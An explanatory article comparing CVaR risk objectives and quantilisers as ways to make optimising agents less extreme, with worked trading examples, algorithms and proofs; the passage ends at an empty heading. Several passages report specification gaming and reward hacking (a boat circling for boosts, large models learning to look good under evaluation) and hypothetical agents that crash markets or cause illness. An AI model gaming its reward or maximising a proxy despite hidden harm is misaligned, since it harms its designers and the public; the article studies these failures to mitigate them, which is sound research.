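# CVaR objectives and quantilisation: two ways to make an optimiser less extreme

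## What problem are the two ideas meant to solve?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) objectives and quantilisation are two ways to change how an optimising agent chooses actions. The textbook agent of decision theory scores every possible outcome, works out each action's average score, and takes the action with the highest average. An agent with a CVaR objective averages only each action's worst outcomes, say the worst 5%, and takes the action with the highest such average. A quantiliser starts with a set of actions that its designers trust to be fairly safe, such as those a human would take in the same position, and picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent of them.

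Researchers have proposed both ideas as safer than plain maximisation, but with different dangers in mind. CVaR comes from finance, where the score is money and the danger is bad luck. AI safety researchers developed quantilisation to address the danger that the score leaves something out.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilisers as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the danger of an incomplete score with a trading agent. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, describes an agent that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit is the obvious score for its designers to choose, because it is easy to measure and a human trader who makes more of it is usually doing the job better. Profit is then the agent's proxy utility, U, the score by which it ranks its actions.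 A crash is a hidden cost, c, meaning harm that U does not record. The designers care about U − c, while the agent goes by U alone. An agent that always takes the action with the highest U is a maximiser. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the same split with the sign reversed, defining true performance as the explicit reward plus an implicit one that the designer never wrote down.

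### The basic terms, with numbers

Suppose the trading agent has five plans for the day. In this invented example, amounts are in thousands of dollars, and if a plan has two possible results, they are equally likely.

| Plan | Share of days on which human traders use it | Profit | Proxy utility U (average profit) | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 60% | 2 for certain | 2 | 0 |
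| Index fund | 29.9% | +20 or −10 | 5 | 0 |
| One volatile share | 5% | +100 or −84 | 8 | 0 |
| Researched trade | 5% | +11 or +9 | 10 | 0 |
| Fake orders that set off a crash | 0.1% | 40 for certain | 40 | 1,000 |

An action is a single thing the agent does, such as placing one order. A policy is a rule that sets what the agent does in each situation, either by naming one action or by giving each action a probability. Strictly speaking, each row of the table is a policy for the whole day. Carey handles tasks with many steps by treating the choice of a policy as one large action, and the same shortcut works for the table.

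The return is the total reward that a policy earns in one run. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) gives the usual formula, R₀ + dR₁ + d²R₂ + …, where R₀, R₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and d is a discount factor of at most 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return is random because chance can change the rewards a policy earns from one run to the next. In the trading example, the reward is profit and nothing is discounted, so the index fund's return is 20 on a good day and −10 on a bad one.

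Expected utility is the average utility across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the index fund it is ½ × 20 + ½ × (−10) = 5. A maximiser sends the fake orders because they have the highest expected utility of the five options.

The second column of the table is a base distribution γ, a distribution over actions that the designers trust to be fairly safe on average. It can still include harmful actions. In the example, a human trader does something disastrous one day in a thousand, so a plan drawn at random from γ has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Its expected proxy utility is about 3.6, which leaves the designers about 2.6 better off. The maximiser's plan has a proxy utility of 40 and a hidden cost of 1,000, which leaves them 960 worse off.

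A quantile is the value that cuts off a given share of a distribution. CVaR cuts the distribution of a single plan's results. For the volatile share, the boundary of the worst half of days lies at −84. A quantiliser cuts the distribution of the plans themselves, using the weights in the second column of the table. The top tenth by U contains the fake orders, the researched trade and nearly all of the volatile-share days, and its boundary lies at U = 8.

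### Why a hidden cost can grow as the proxy goes up

The table is constructed to put the worst hidden cost next to the highest score. The reasons to expect the same pattern elsewhere are known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recounts his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something.

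Designers generally choose a proxy, U, because it matched their goal in the cases they had seen, which were mostly ordinary. A maximiser, however, searches all the actions available to it. Harm that U leaves out does not lower a plan's score, so the maximiser will prefer a harmful shortcut to every harmless plan if the shortcut scores even slightly higher. A wider search is more likely to find such a shortcut, so a more capable agent can serve its designers worse than a less capable one maximising the same score.

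Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the law, and two of them matter most for the comparison of CVaR with quantilisation. Regressional Goodhart is the mild one. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will find that they play less well than their height suggested, because the selection favours people whose height overstates their ability. The coach loses part of the expected gain and may still end up with a better team than a random draw would give. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes the choice out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated at all. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of it: the proxy works well until the agent is strong enough to leave the familiar range, and then behaviour changes sharply. (The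 remaining two are causal Goodhart, where raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because the link between them was never causal, and adversarial Goodhart, where some other agent manipulates the proxy.)

Hidden costs do not always grow, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and proxy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. We can picture the test as keeping only the options whose proxy score is above some high quantile, then raising the quantile. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options falls towards zero, and further optimisation becomes useless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the weak Goodhart regime. In the strong regime, the tail is heavier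 still, the correlation is negative, and each further step of optimisation does damage. The trading example is in the strong regime because a single discrepancy of 1,000 is far larger than any profit in the table.

Small versions of the problem are easy to find in trained systems. Carey's examples include an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that drove in a tight circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race, and simulated creatures, evolved for walking speed, that grew large legs and fell over. The failure seldom looks so absurd in today's large AI models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but later the model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming.

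None of these cases is a catastrophe, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most recorded examples of reward hacking are benign. Their argument for expecting worse is a theorem about a very capable agent, one that knows its environment and takes the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Under certain conditions, almost any proxy that scores only outcomes leads such an agent to disaster, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an agent that maintained an energy grid's software by acting at random would hardly get a change accepted, let alone do serious harm, but a highly competent agent would not be limited in this way. How worrying this is depends on whether real tasks meet the conditions, which the theorem does not establish. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount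 both averts the disaster and brings valuable results. Quantilisation rests on a similar hope, that limited optimisation keeps most of the benefit.

### Three senses of "extreme"

People who call an agent's behaviour extreme may be objecting that its outcomes vary widely, that it ranks at the very top on the proxy, or that ordinary people rarely act that way. The trading example distinguishes these three objections.

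The volatile share has a wide spread of outcomes, because chance decides whether the trader ends the day 100 up or 84 down. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) start from this concern in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*. They write that in many applications one wants to keep a policy's average cost low and also penalise the variability that comes from randomness in the system. The fake orders bring in 40 every time, so by this standard they are safe.

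The fake orders are extreme partly because they rank at the top by U. In a forum post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor uses a paperclip factory to illustrate how a metric can correlate with value over its usual range but not at its far end. A factory that makes more paperclips is generally more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for the owner's values.

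The fake orders are also rare, since human traders in the example use them on one day in a thousand. MIRI's announcement describes such plans as ones that γ labels "bizarre", and gives the example of an AI system that is meant to cure cancer but lowers cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. In the post *When to use quantilization*, Carey offers a reason to treat rarity as a sign of danger. People who teach a task may forget to mention some possible failures in the reward, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. The disasters they leave out should therefore mostly involve things that people seldom do. This is an assumption about the teachers, and it fails where ordinary behaviour does harm that nobody has noticed.

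Actions that rank highly are often rare, but neither property implies the other. Professional traders would rarely pick shares by rolling dice, and doing so would probably score poorly. Without the fake orders on the list, the researched trade would rank first, and human traders use it on one day in twenty.

CVaR addresses the spread of outcomes by giving a low score to a policy whose worst outcomes are very bad, however good its average is. Quantilisation limits how strongly the agent favours top-ranked actions and rare ones. The agent draws at random from a whole top slice of the base distribution γ, so it can make an action only a limited number of times as likely as it is under γ. If the slice is the top 10%, the limit is ten times.

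### Where the two ideas come from

CVaR is the older idea. According to Chow and Ghavamzadeh, the dominant approach to financial risk for more than fifty years was to weigh the mean of a return against its variance, as Harry Markowitz had proposed. Variance counts unexpected gains as risk, just like unexpected losses. Value-at-risk (VaR) measures only the bad end of the distribution. It is the return that separates a given fraction of worst outcomes from the rest, but it doesn't show how bad those outcomes get.

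Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, worked with CVaR, the average loss beyond the boundary. This quantity was also known in finance as mean excess loss, mean shortfall or tail VaR. They introduced a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. For large portfolios, it often reduces to linear programming, which is standard and fast. They intended the technique for banks, brokers and fund managers, but noted that it would also work outside finance.

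Others then extended it to problems in which an agent acts many times and each action changes the situation it faces next. In 2014, Chow and Ghavamzadeh still called CVaR optimisation "a rather novel subject" in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its policy from rewards by trial and error. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) presented a method for training a policy to maximise the CVaR of its total return. Work on such methods continues, for example in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

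Quantilisers have a shorter history. Much of the discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Quantilization* page dates Taylor's first post to 28 September 2015 and her post on Goodhart's law to 9 January 2016. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appears in the list of papers for *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). MIRI presented quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing, the older idea of settling for an option that is good enough. Carey ran experiments on three small simulated tasks in 2019. The LessWrong page, last edited in December 2024, still describes a quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

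## How does a CVaR objective work?

The designers of an agent with a CVaR objective have to decide what fraction α of the returns counts as the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 10%, 5% and 1% as the common choices in finance.

### VaR and CVaR on one example

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns: −50, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Their mean is 31. If α is 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst fifth of returns, −50 and 0, which is −25. VaR is the boundary of that fifth. Formally, it is the lowest return z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least α. The chance of getting −50 or less is 0.1 and the chance of getting 0 or less is 0.2, so VaR is 0.

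A rival policy that returns 5 every time has a CVaR of 5. A tail-averse agent with α = 0.2 therefore takes the rival policy and gives up 26 points of mean return. At α = 1 every return counts and CVaR equals the mean, so the agent would take the first policy, as a maximiser of expected utility does. At α = 0.1 only the worst return counts, and the first policy's CVaR is −50. The agent's choice between these two policies switches at an α of about 0.54.

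The worst fraction need not contain a whole number of outcomes. At α = 0.25 it contains two and a half of the ten returns, so CVaR gives the third-worst return half weight and comes to (−50 + 0 + 5) / 2.5 = −18. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the definition to such cases, which are common in practice because so many models rest on a finite set of scenarios. One formula covers them all:

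CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β dβ

This is the average of VaR over all levels β from 0 to α. In the example, VaR is −50 at levels up to 0.1 and 0 at levels from there to 0.2, which again averages −25. (Any number from 0 to 10 would separate the worst fifth from the rest. The usual definition of VaR takes the lower end, while *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* takes the upper end, 10. CVaR is −25 either way.)

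### Why researchers prefer CVaR to VaR

If the worst return in the example were −5,000 instead of −50, VaR would still be 0, but CVaR would fall to −2,500. An agent that maximised VaR would be indifferent between the two versions of the policy.

CVaR is also a coherent risk measure. The term comes from Philippe Artzner and colleagues, who proposed four conditions that any sensible measure of financial risk should meet. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, explains them by treating a portfolio's risk as the cash its owner should hold in reserve. A portfolio that never does worse than another should need no more cash. Adding a guaranteed loss should raise the reserve by the amount of that loss, and doubling the portfolio should double the reserve. Two portfolios held together should need no more cash than the two held separately, because gains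 on one may offset losses on the other.

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise gain or lose nothing. At α = 0.05, each loan has a VaR of 0 because the chance of a loss is below 5%, so neither would need a reserve. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is −100. Under VaR, the two loans are therefore riskier together than the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is −80 for each loan and about −103 for the pair, so the pair needs a smaller reserve than the total of 160 for the two loans separately.

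The older practice of weighing the mean against the variance breaks the condition about portfolios that never do worse. Rockafellar points out that it can rate one portfolio as less risky than another even though the first is certain to turn out worse. He also mentions doubts about the condition that doubling a portfolio exactly doubles its risk, but CVaR also satisfies the looser condition he offers as a replacement. Coherence only requires the scores of different gambles to be consistent with each other, so a coherent measure of profit can still ignore every harm that doesn't show up in profit.

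### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result removes that step. Written for returns, it is

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }

Here R is the return, η (eta) is a trial value for the boundary, and E stands for the average over all outcomes. The term max(η − R, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which a return lies below η, and it is 0 for returns above η. In the example, with α = 0.2, four trial values give these results:

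| Trial boundary η | Average shortfall | η − average shortfall / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | −50 |
| 0 | 5 | −25 |
| 10 | 7 | −25 |
| 20 | 10 | −30 |

At η = 0, only the return of −50 falls short, by 50. The average shortfall over the ten outcomes is 5, and 0 − 5/0.2 = −25, which is the CVaR computed earlier.

Raising η by one small unit adds one unit to the first term. It also increases the shortfall of each return below η by one unit, so the second term subtracts an additional amount equal to the share of returns below η, divided by α. Raising η therefore increases the expression while that share is less than α and lowers it once the share exceeds α. The expression is highest when η is the VaR, where it equals the average of the returns in the tail. It is equally high at η = 0 and η = 10 because exactly a fifth of the returns lie below any η between them.

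The original version is stated for losses, so it has a minimum where this one has a maximum, and an investor minimises over the portfolio and η together. VaR is hard to optimise from sampled scenarios because it can have many local minima as the portfolio changes. With CVaR, any local minimum is also a global minimum, provided that losses are a convex function of the holdings.

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares, with normally distributed returns. They had a known answer to check against. For normal returns and a binding requirement on the average return, they proved that the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the best VaR and the best CVaR. CVaR leads to a different portfolio only if one of those conditions fails, for instance because large losses are more common than a normal distribution allows.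 (CVaR has a further form, as a worst case over reweighted probabilities, which is the one that connects it with quantilisation.)

### Training a policy on its worst runs

An investor's choice of portfolio does not usually move the market, so a single set of sampled scenarios will do for judging every portfolio. In reinforcement learning the agent's actions affect what happens next, and a changed policy needs fresh runs. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor dealt with this by means of an algorithm now generally known as CVaR policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. One round of training goes as follows:

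1. Run N episodes, meaning complete runs of the task, with the current policy, and record the actions and the return of each.
2. Sort the episodes by return and keep the worst αN. The highest return among those is the estimated VaR, v.
3. Give each of these episodes the weight R − v, which is either zero or negative.
4. For each one, work out the change in the parameters that would make its actions more likely, and multiply that change by the weight.
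5. Average the results over the αN episodes, move the parameters a small step in that direction, and start again.

The step direction is (1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − v) ∇ log P(actions in episode i), where the sum runs over the worst αN episodes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The agent does not need to know the rules by which its environment changes.

If the ten returns in the example came from ten episodes and α were 0.2, the algorithm would keep the episodes with returns of −50 and 0 and give them weights of −50 and 0. The update would make the actions in the −50 episode less likely, and the other nine episodes would have no effect. No episode ever gets a positive weight, so the policy improves only by making the actions in its worst episodes less likely.

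The algorithm must subtract v in step 3. Ordinary policy gradient methods, which maximise the mean return, also subtract a constant to reduce noise, but they can use any constant. For CVaR the constant must be the VaR, because changing the policy also moves the boundary of the tail. Suppose every return in the example were 100 higher and the algorithm left out the subtraction. The two worst episodes would have weights of 50 and 100, and training would make their actions more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor show that the error from this omission can be arbitrarily large and does not vanish with more episodes. With the subtraction, the estimate approaches the true gradient as N grows, and under further technical conditions the policy converges to a local optimum.

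They tried the algorithm on Tetris, with a scoring rule that gave 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once. A player can therefore collect many small rewards or build up the board and wait for a large one. They set α to 0.05 and N to 1,000, so each update used 50 games. Compared with ordinary policy gradient, the algorithm produced a lower average score and a higher CVaR. The clearest difference was that the CVaR policy avoided making deep wells, the narrow gaps between filled columns that can earn many points when filled but raise the board in the meantime.

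At α = 0.01 and N = 200, an update would be based on two games. Importance sampling, which draws bad games more often and then corrects for the oversampling, more than doubled the speed of convergence in that setting.

### Static and dynamic CVaR

The example and Tetris both use static CVaR, which applies once, to the total return of a whole run. In dynamic CVaR, the agent applies the measure at every step to the possible values of the next situation, which are themselves CVaRs.

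Dynamic CVaR's pessimism compounds across steps. For example, if two fair coin flips each pay 10 or 0, the four equally likely totals are 0, 10, 10 and 20. With α = 0.5, static CVaR is the average of the worse half, 0 and 10, which is 5. Dynamic CVaR values the second flip at its worse outcome, 0, and then does the same with the first, so it values the pair at 0.

An agent can compute dynamic CVaR by working backwards from the end of the task, one step at a time. Static CVaR does not break up into steps like this, and the best policy for it generally depends on what has already happened. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows why. Once η is fixed, the formula penalises only totals below η, so a gamble can be worth taking for an agent that has already earned far more than η, but not for one that has earned less at the same point in the task. The standard solution is to include the running total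 in the state. Many algorithms, including the one for Tetris, leave it out for simplicity and still learn sensible policies.

Some methods described as CVaR optimisation optimise something else, because at each step they pick the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* cites counterexamples in which this procedure finds neither the best static policy nor the best dynamic one.

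Dynamic CVaR also has the problem of rare data. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), the best known upper bound on the number of samples it needs grows as 1/α². Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 400, although a particular task may need far fewer samples.

### Blindness to success

CVaR policy gradient uses only a fraction α of its data, which makes learning slow. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) found that learning can also stop altogether, because the good runs never enter the update and the policy cannot learn from them. The paper calls this cause "blindness to success".

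Their simplest demonstration is the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. A short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route has the highest mean return, but a longer route around the zone has the highest CVaR at α = 0.05. CVaR policy gradient kept 20 of the 400 episodes drawn for each update.

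It never learned the long route. In most updates, all 20 of the worst episodes were ones in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target and ended with a return of −32. The estimated VaR was then also −32, so every weight R − v was zero and the policy did not change. The agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those were among the worst 20, so they had no effect on the update.

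Greenberg and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of escaping this state. If a fraction β of a policy's returns are tied at the lowest value, and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most n · exp(−2N(β − α)²). With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, it is below one in ten million even after a million updates. The theorem depends on exact ties, which the earlier convergence proof excluded by assuming that returns vary continuously. Ties are common in tasks with a few fixed rewards, and even without them the good runs still go unused.

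Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. Training starts with α = 1, so that all runs count, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. A sampler also makes difficult conditions more frequent, such as episodes where the guard imposes a large penalty, and the update corrects for the change. The Guarded Maze needed both parts. The agent learned the short route when only the gradual α was used, because it had lost too much of its risk aversion, and it remained blind to success when only the sampler was used.

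The same pattern appeared in a driving game, where the agent had to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader braked hard in roughly 4% of episodes, and α was 0.01. CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Plain CVaR policy gradient did worse on CVaR than ordinary policy gradient, even though CVaR was its objective. In a third task, renting servers to handle user requests, plain CVaR policy gradient kept eight servers running at all times, while the CeSoR agent ran five and added more when demand peaked.

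### Better algorithms

CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which may be possible in a simulator but often isn't in the real world. Later methods try to avoid this requirement. One of them, from *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization*, combines an adjustable policy with one trained to maximise the mean, so that every run contributes to at least part of the result. It works best if caution matters in only a few situations, as when driving on a mostly empty road.

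Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. It replaces every return above the VaR with the VaR, then maximises the mean. In the ten-return example, capping at 0 leaves one return of −50 and nine of 0. Their mean is −5, and dividing by α gives −25, the CVaR. Training now uses all ten episodes, because an episode that reaches the cap counts as better than one that does not. However, the right cap is the VaR of the best policy, which is unknown at the start.

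Yudong Luo and Erick Delage present the most successful recent method in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α. Unlike static CVaR, static VaR can be optimised step by step, with updates that use all the data, so Luo and Delage train on a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The two terms are equal in theory, so the goal stays the same, but the VaR term also lets good runs influence the policy.

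They compared the methods on three tasks designed to make a cautious policy easy to recognise, using only 20 episodes per update and repeating each experiment ten times. In a maze with one square of very uncertain reward, plain CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping reached high returns but, even with the correct cap, did not avoid the risky square in every repetition. The new method quickly settled on the safe route.

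It was the only method that came close to always landing on the left half of the ground in a moon-landing game where landing on the right half added a large random bonus or penalty. It also combined high returns with caution in a pole-balancing task. Luo and Delage do not settle whether their VaR update converges from an arbitrary starting point, and they note that designing tasks where caution is meaningful is itself a research problem.

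*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which is about choosing when to stop a random process, still lists blindness to success as a defect of the standard algorithm. Its method changes the tail level gradually during training and estimates the boundary directly from each batch of runs.

An agent trained with a CVaR objective may therefore look mild only because it learned badly. Plain CVaR policy gradient produced an agent that did not find its way around the guard, one that kept too far behind the leader and one that paid for idle servers. CeSoR found a policy with a higher CVaR in all three tasks, so the objective did not require this caution. In the pole-balancing task, however, plain CVaR policy gradient learned slowly but did stay away from the noisy region, as the objective requires. Better algorithms remove only the caution that comes from stalled training, which brings the agent closer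 to the available policy with the highest CVaR.

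## How does a quantiliser work, and what does it guarantee?

A q-quantiliser ranks actions by proxy utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution γ. Carey calls q the leniency, since a larger q admits lower-ranked actions. The quantiliser's probability of taking an action a, written Q(a), is

- γ(a)/q if the action lies wholly inside the top fraction,
- the remaining probability if it lies across the boundary,
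- 0 if it lies below the boundary.

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the trading example, the top tenth of γ contains 0.1 percentage points of fake orders, 5 of the researched trade and 4.9 of the volatile share. A 0.1-quantiliser therefore sends fake orders with probability 1%, makes the researched trade with probability 50% and buys the volatile share with probability 49%. It never buys the index fund or the bonds.

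At q = 1, the top fraction is all of γ, so the quantiliser imitates the human traders. As q approaches 0, the quantiliser becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions with nonzero probability under γ.

| q | Chance of fake orders | Expected proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | Worth to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
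| 0.1 | 1% | 9.3 | 10 | −0.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 13 | 100 | −87 |
| 0.001 (maximisation) | 100% | 40 | 1,000 | −960 |

The designers do best at q = 0.4. At q = 0.1, the quantiliser is already worse for them than plain imitation, although its proxy utility is more than twice as high.

### The limit on expected hidden cost

Real designers could not fill in the last two columns of the table, because they do not know the hidden costs. What they can have is an upper limit. It follows from the definition, which never gives an action more than γ(a)/q:

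Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a

This is a reweighting cap, a limit on how many times more likely an event can be under one distribution than under another. Here the limit is 1/q. It also applies to groups of actions, since we can add up the inequality over the actions in a group.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

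Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from γ. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of γ, and a 0.01-quantiliser's is at most 100 times that of γ.

The derivation holds whichever actions are harmful. In the table, the fake orders have all the hidden cost and the highest score, so the expected cost reaches the limit in every row. If the fake orders were harmless and the volatile share had a hidden cost of 20, the expected cost under γ would still be 1, and for the 0.1-quantiliser it would be 0.49 × 20 = 9.8, just under the limit of 10. If only the bonds had a hidden cost, the 0.1-quantiliser would incur none of it.

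The limit is relative to the base distribution, so it helps only if the expected harm under that distribution is low. It also limits only the average harm, so the 0.1-quantiliser can still send the fake orders on one day in a hundred.

MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer an old objection to satisficing. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it, because a maximiser will usually succeed. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if people rarely do. If an action drawn from γ has a one-in-a-million chance of handing the task to a maximiser, the chance for a 0.01-quantiliser is at most one in ten thousand.

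### Why a quantiliser makes the best use of the limit

Other agents could also keep their expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of γ, but Taylor proved that none of them achieves a higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantiliser. In her proof below, P stands for the probabilities of any candidate agent.

1. Require that P's expected cost is at most 1/q times γ's for every cost function that is never negative. The requirement covers all of them because the designers do not know which one is real.
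2. Suppose P breaks the cap for some action a*, so that P(a*) > γ(a*)/q.
3. Choose the cost function that is 1/γ(a*) for a* and 0 for everything else. Its expected value under γ is exactly 1. Under P it is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q.
4. P therefore violates the requirement in step 1. Any agent that meets the requirement must obey the cap for every action.
5. To get the most proxy utility under the cap, give the top-ranked action its full allowance of γ(a)/q, then the next, and continue down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the q-quantiliser.

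Any other way of spending the probability in step 5 leaves part of a higher-ranked action's allowance unused while giving probability to a lower-ranked one. Moving some probability up the ranking would then raise the expected proxy utility without breaking the cap. (If γ(a*) is 0, step 3 needs a small change: any positive cost on a* costs nothing under γ and something under P, so no multiple of γ's cost is large enough.)

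An agent that makes the researched trade every day shows what the theorem does and does not cover. It is 20 times as likely as human traders to make that trade, so its cap is 20, the same as a 0.05-quantiliser's. Its expected proxy utility is 10, while the quantiliser's is 10.6. In this example the agent would still be far better for the designers, because the researched trade has no hidden cost. But if the designers don't know that, then as far as they can tell, the harm could just as well come from the researched trade.

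The same argument explains why a quantiliser picks at random. An agent that always takes one action a makes it 1/γ(a) times as likely as it is under γ, which is a huge factor if there are many possible actions. If the agent must choose an exact price from a continuous range, each price has probability zero under γ, so the agent has no guarantee. *When to use quantilization* points out that agents that maximise a mixture of proxy utility and similarity to human behaviour also tend to settle on a single action, whose hidden cost has no upper limit.

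### The worst hidden cost

Taylor later derived the same agent differently, by treating the proxy utility U as an estimate of the designers' true utility. The designers know that the estimate is good in ordinary cases, meaning its average error over actions drawn from γ is at most some number k. The error on a rare action can still be large. In the trading example, the error of 1,000 on the fake orders adds only 1 to the average.

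How should the agent choose if it knows only this much? One cautious answer is to imagine an opponent who sees the agent's probabilities and then picks the hidden cost that hurts most, within the limit of k on average under γ. The opponent's best move is to load the whole cost on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the expected hidden cost is t × k. Among all agents whose largest factor is 1/q, the q-quantiliser has the highest expected proxy utility, so it also has the best guarantee:

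worth to the designers ≥ (expected proxy utility of the q-quantiliser) − k/q

The agent should pick the q that maximises the right side. If that maximum is negative, the agent should do nothing, assuming that doing nothing is worth 0.

Taylor's k limits the average size of the errors in either direction, so hidden benefits cannot offset hidden harms, and the guarantee holds. Carey's k limits only the net hidden harm, so large hidden benefits in common actions can offset a severe harm in a rare one. Carey proves that if no action has a hidden benefit above b, the guarantee falls by a further b(1 − q)/q, or 9b when q = 0.1. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee for any q below 1.

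The assumption of a worst-case opponent is also questionable, because nobody chooses the hidden cost to do the most damage. The usual defence is that searching for high scores favours actions whose scores overstate their value, so the errors that matter are worse than average. Jeremy Gillen offers this defence in a forum thread on *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, but says he is not happy with it and would like to see alternatives.

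A broader concern, raised in a comment on Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, is that almost any sensible way of restraining an agent is optimal against some opponent. One example is the common practice of penalising a language model's KL divergence from a base model during training. KL divergence measures the average logarithm of the factors by which probabilities have changed, whereas a quantiliser limits the largest factor. Taylor's theorem is therefore a reason to prefer quantilisation only if, as she assumes, the designers trust a base distribution and know almost nothing about the hidden cost except that it is rarely large under that distribution.

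### Choosing q

Lowering q raises the expected proxy utility, but it also raises the possible hidden cost, k/q. In the trading example, the best compromise moves a long way as k changes:

| Average hidden cost under γ (k) | Best q | Guaranteed worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.1 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | none (do nothing) | 0 |

*When to use quantilization* describes how the best q depends on k and on how the actions score. If all actions score about the same, imitating γ is best, because moving away from it can only add risk. If k is 0, the agent can maximise freely among the actions that γ contains. An intermediate q is best when some fairly common actions score much better than the average action. Very small values of q are rarely worthwhile, because halving q doubles k/q, and the proxy utility would have to rise enough to offset that increase.

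All of this requires a value for k. Another option is to set q by dividing γ's cost by the highest hidden cost the designers would accept. If γ's cost is 1 and they would accept 5, q is 0.2. Gillen rejects this as a practical method because designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. He proposes measuring how reliable the proxy is and using that to set the strength of optimisation.

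Gillen's proposed measurement is a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to hold back some labelled examples, test the model on them and add a margin for sampling error. In Gillen's scheme, the agent learns a probability distribution over possible utility functions from examples that people have rated. The bound then determines which utility functions remain plausible. The agent picks the probabilities over policies that give the best result under the worst plausible utility function. A more reliable proxy leaves fewer plausible functions, so the agent optimises harder.

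Gillen tested this only on small artificial examples with invented bounds, which he set at more than ten times the actual error to match the looseness of a known theoretical bound. For a classifier of handwritten digits, that theoretical bound is about 16%, while the estimated true error is 1.8%. A bound this loose would make the agent much more cautious than necessary. A bound also holds only for cases like those in the training data, and provides no information about actions that never occur under γ. One commenter predicted that, whatever q is chosen, developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, since each small step looks harmless.

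### Why not cut off the very top?

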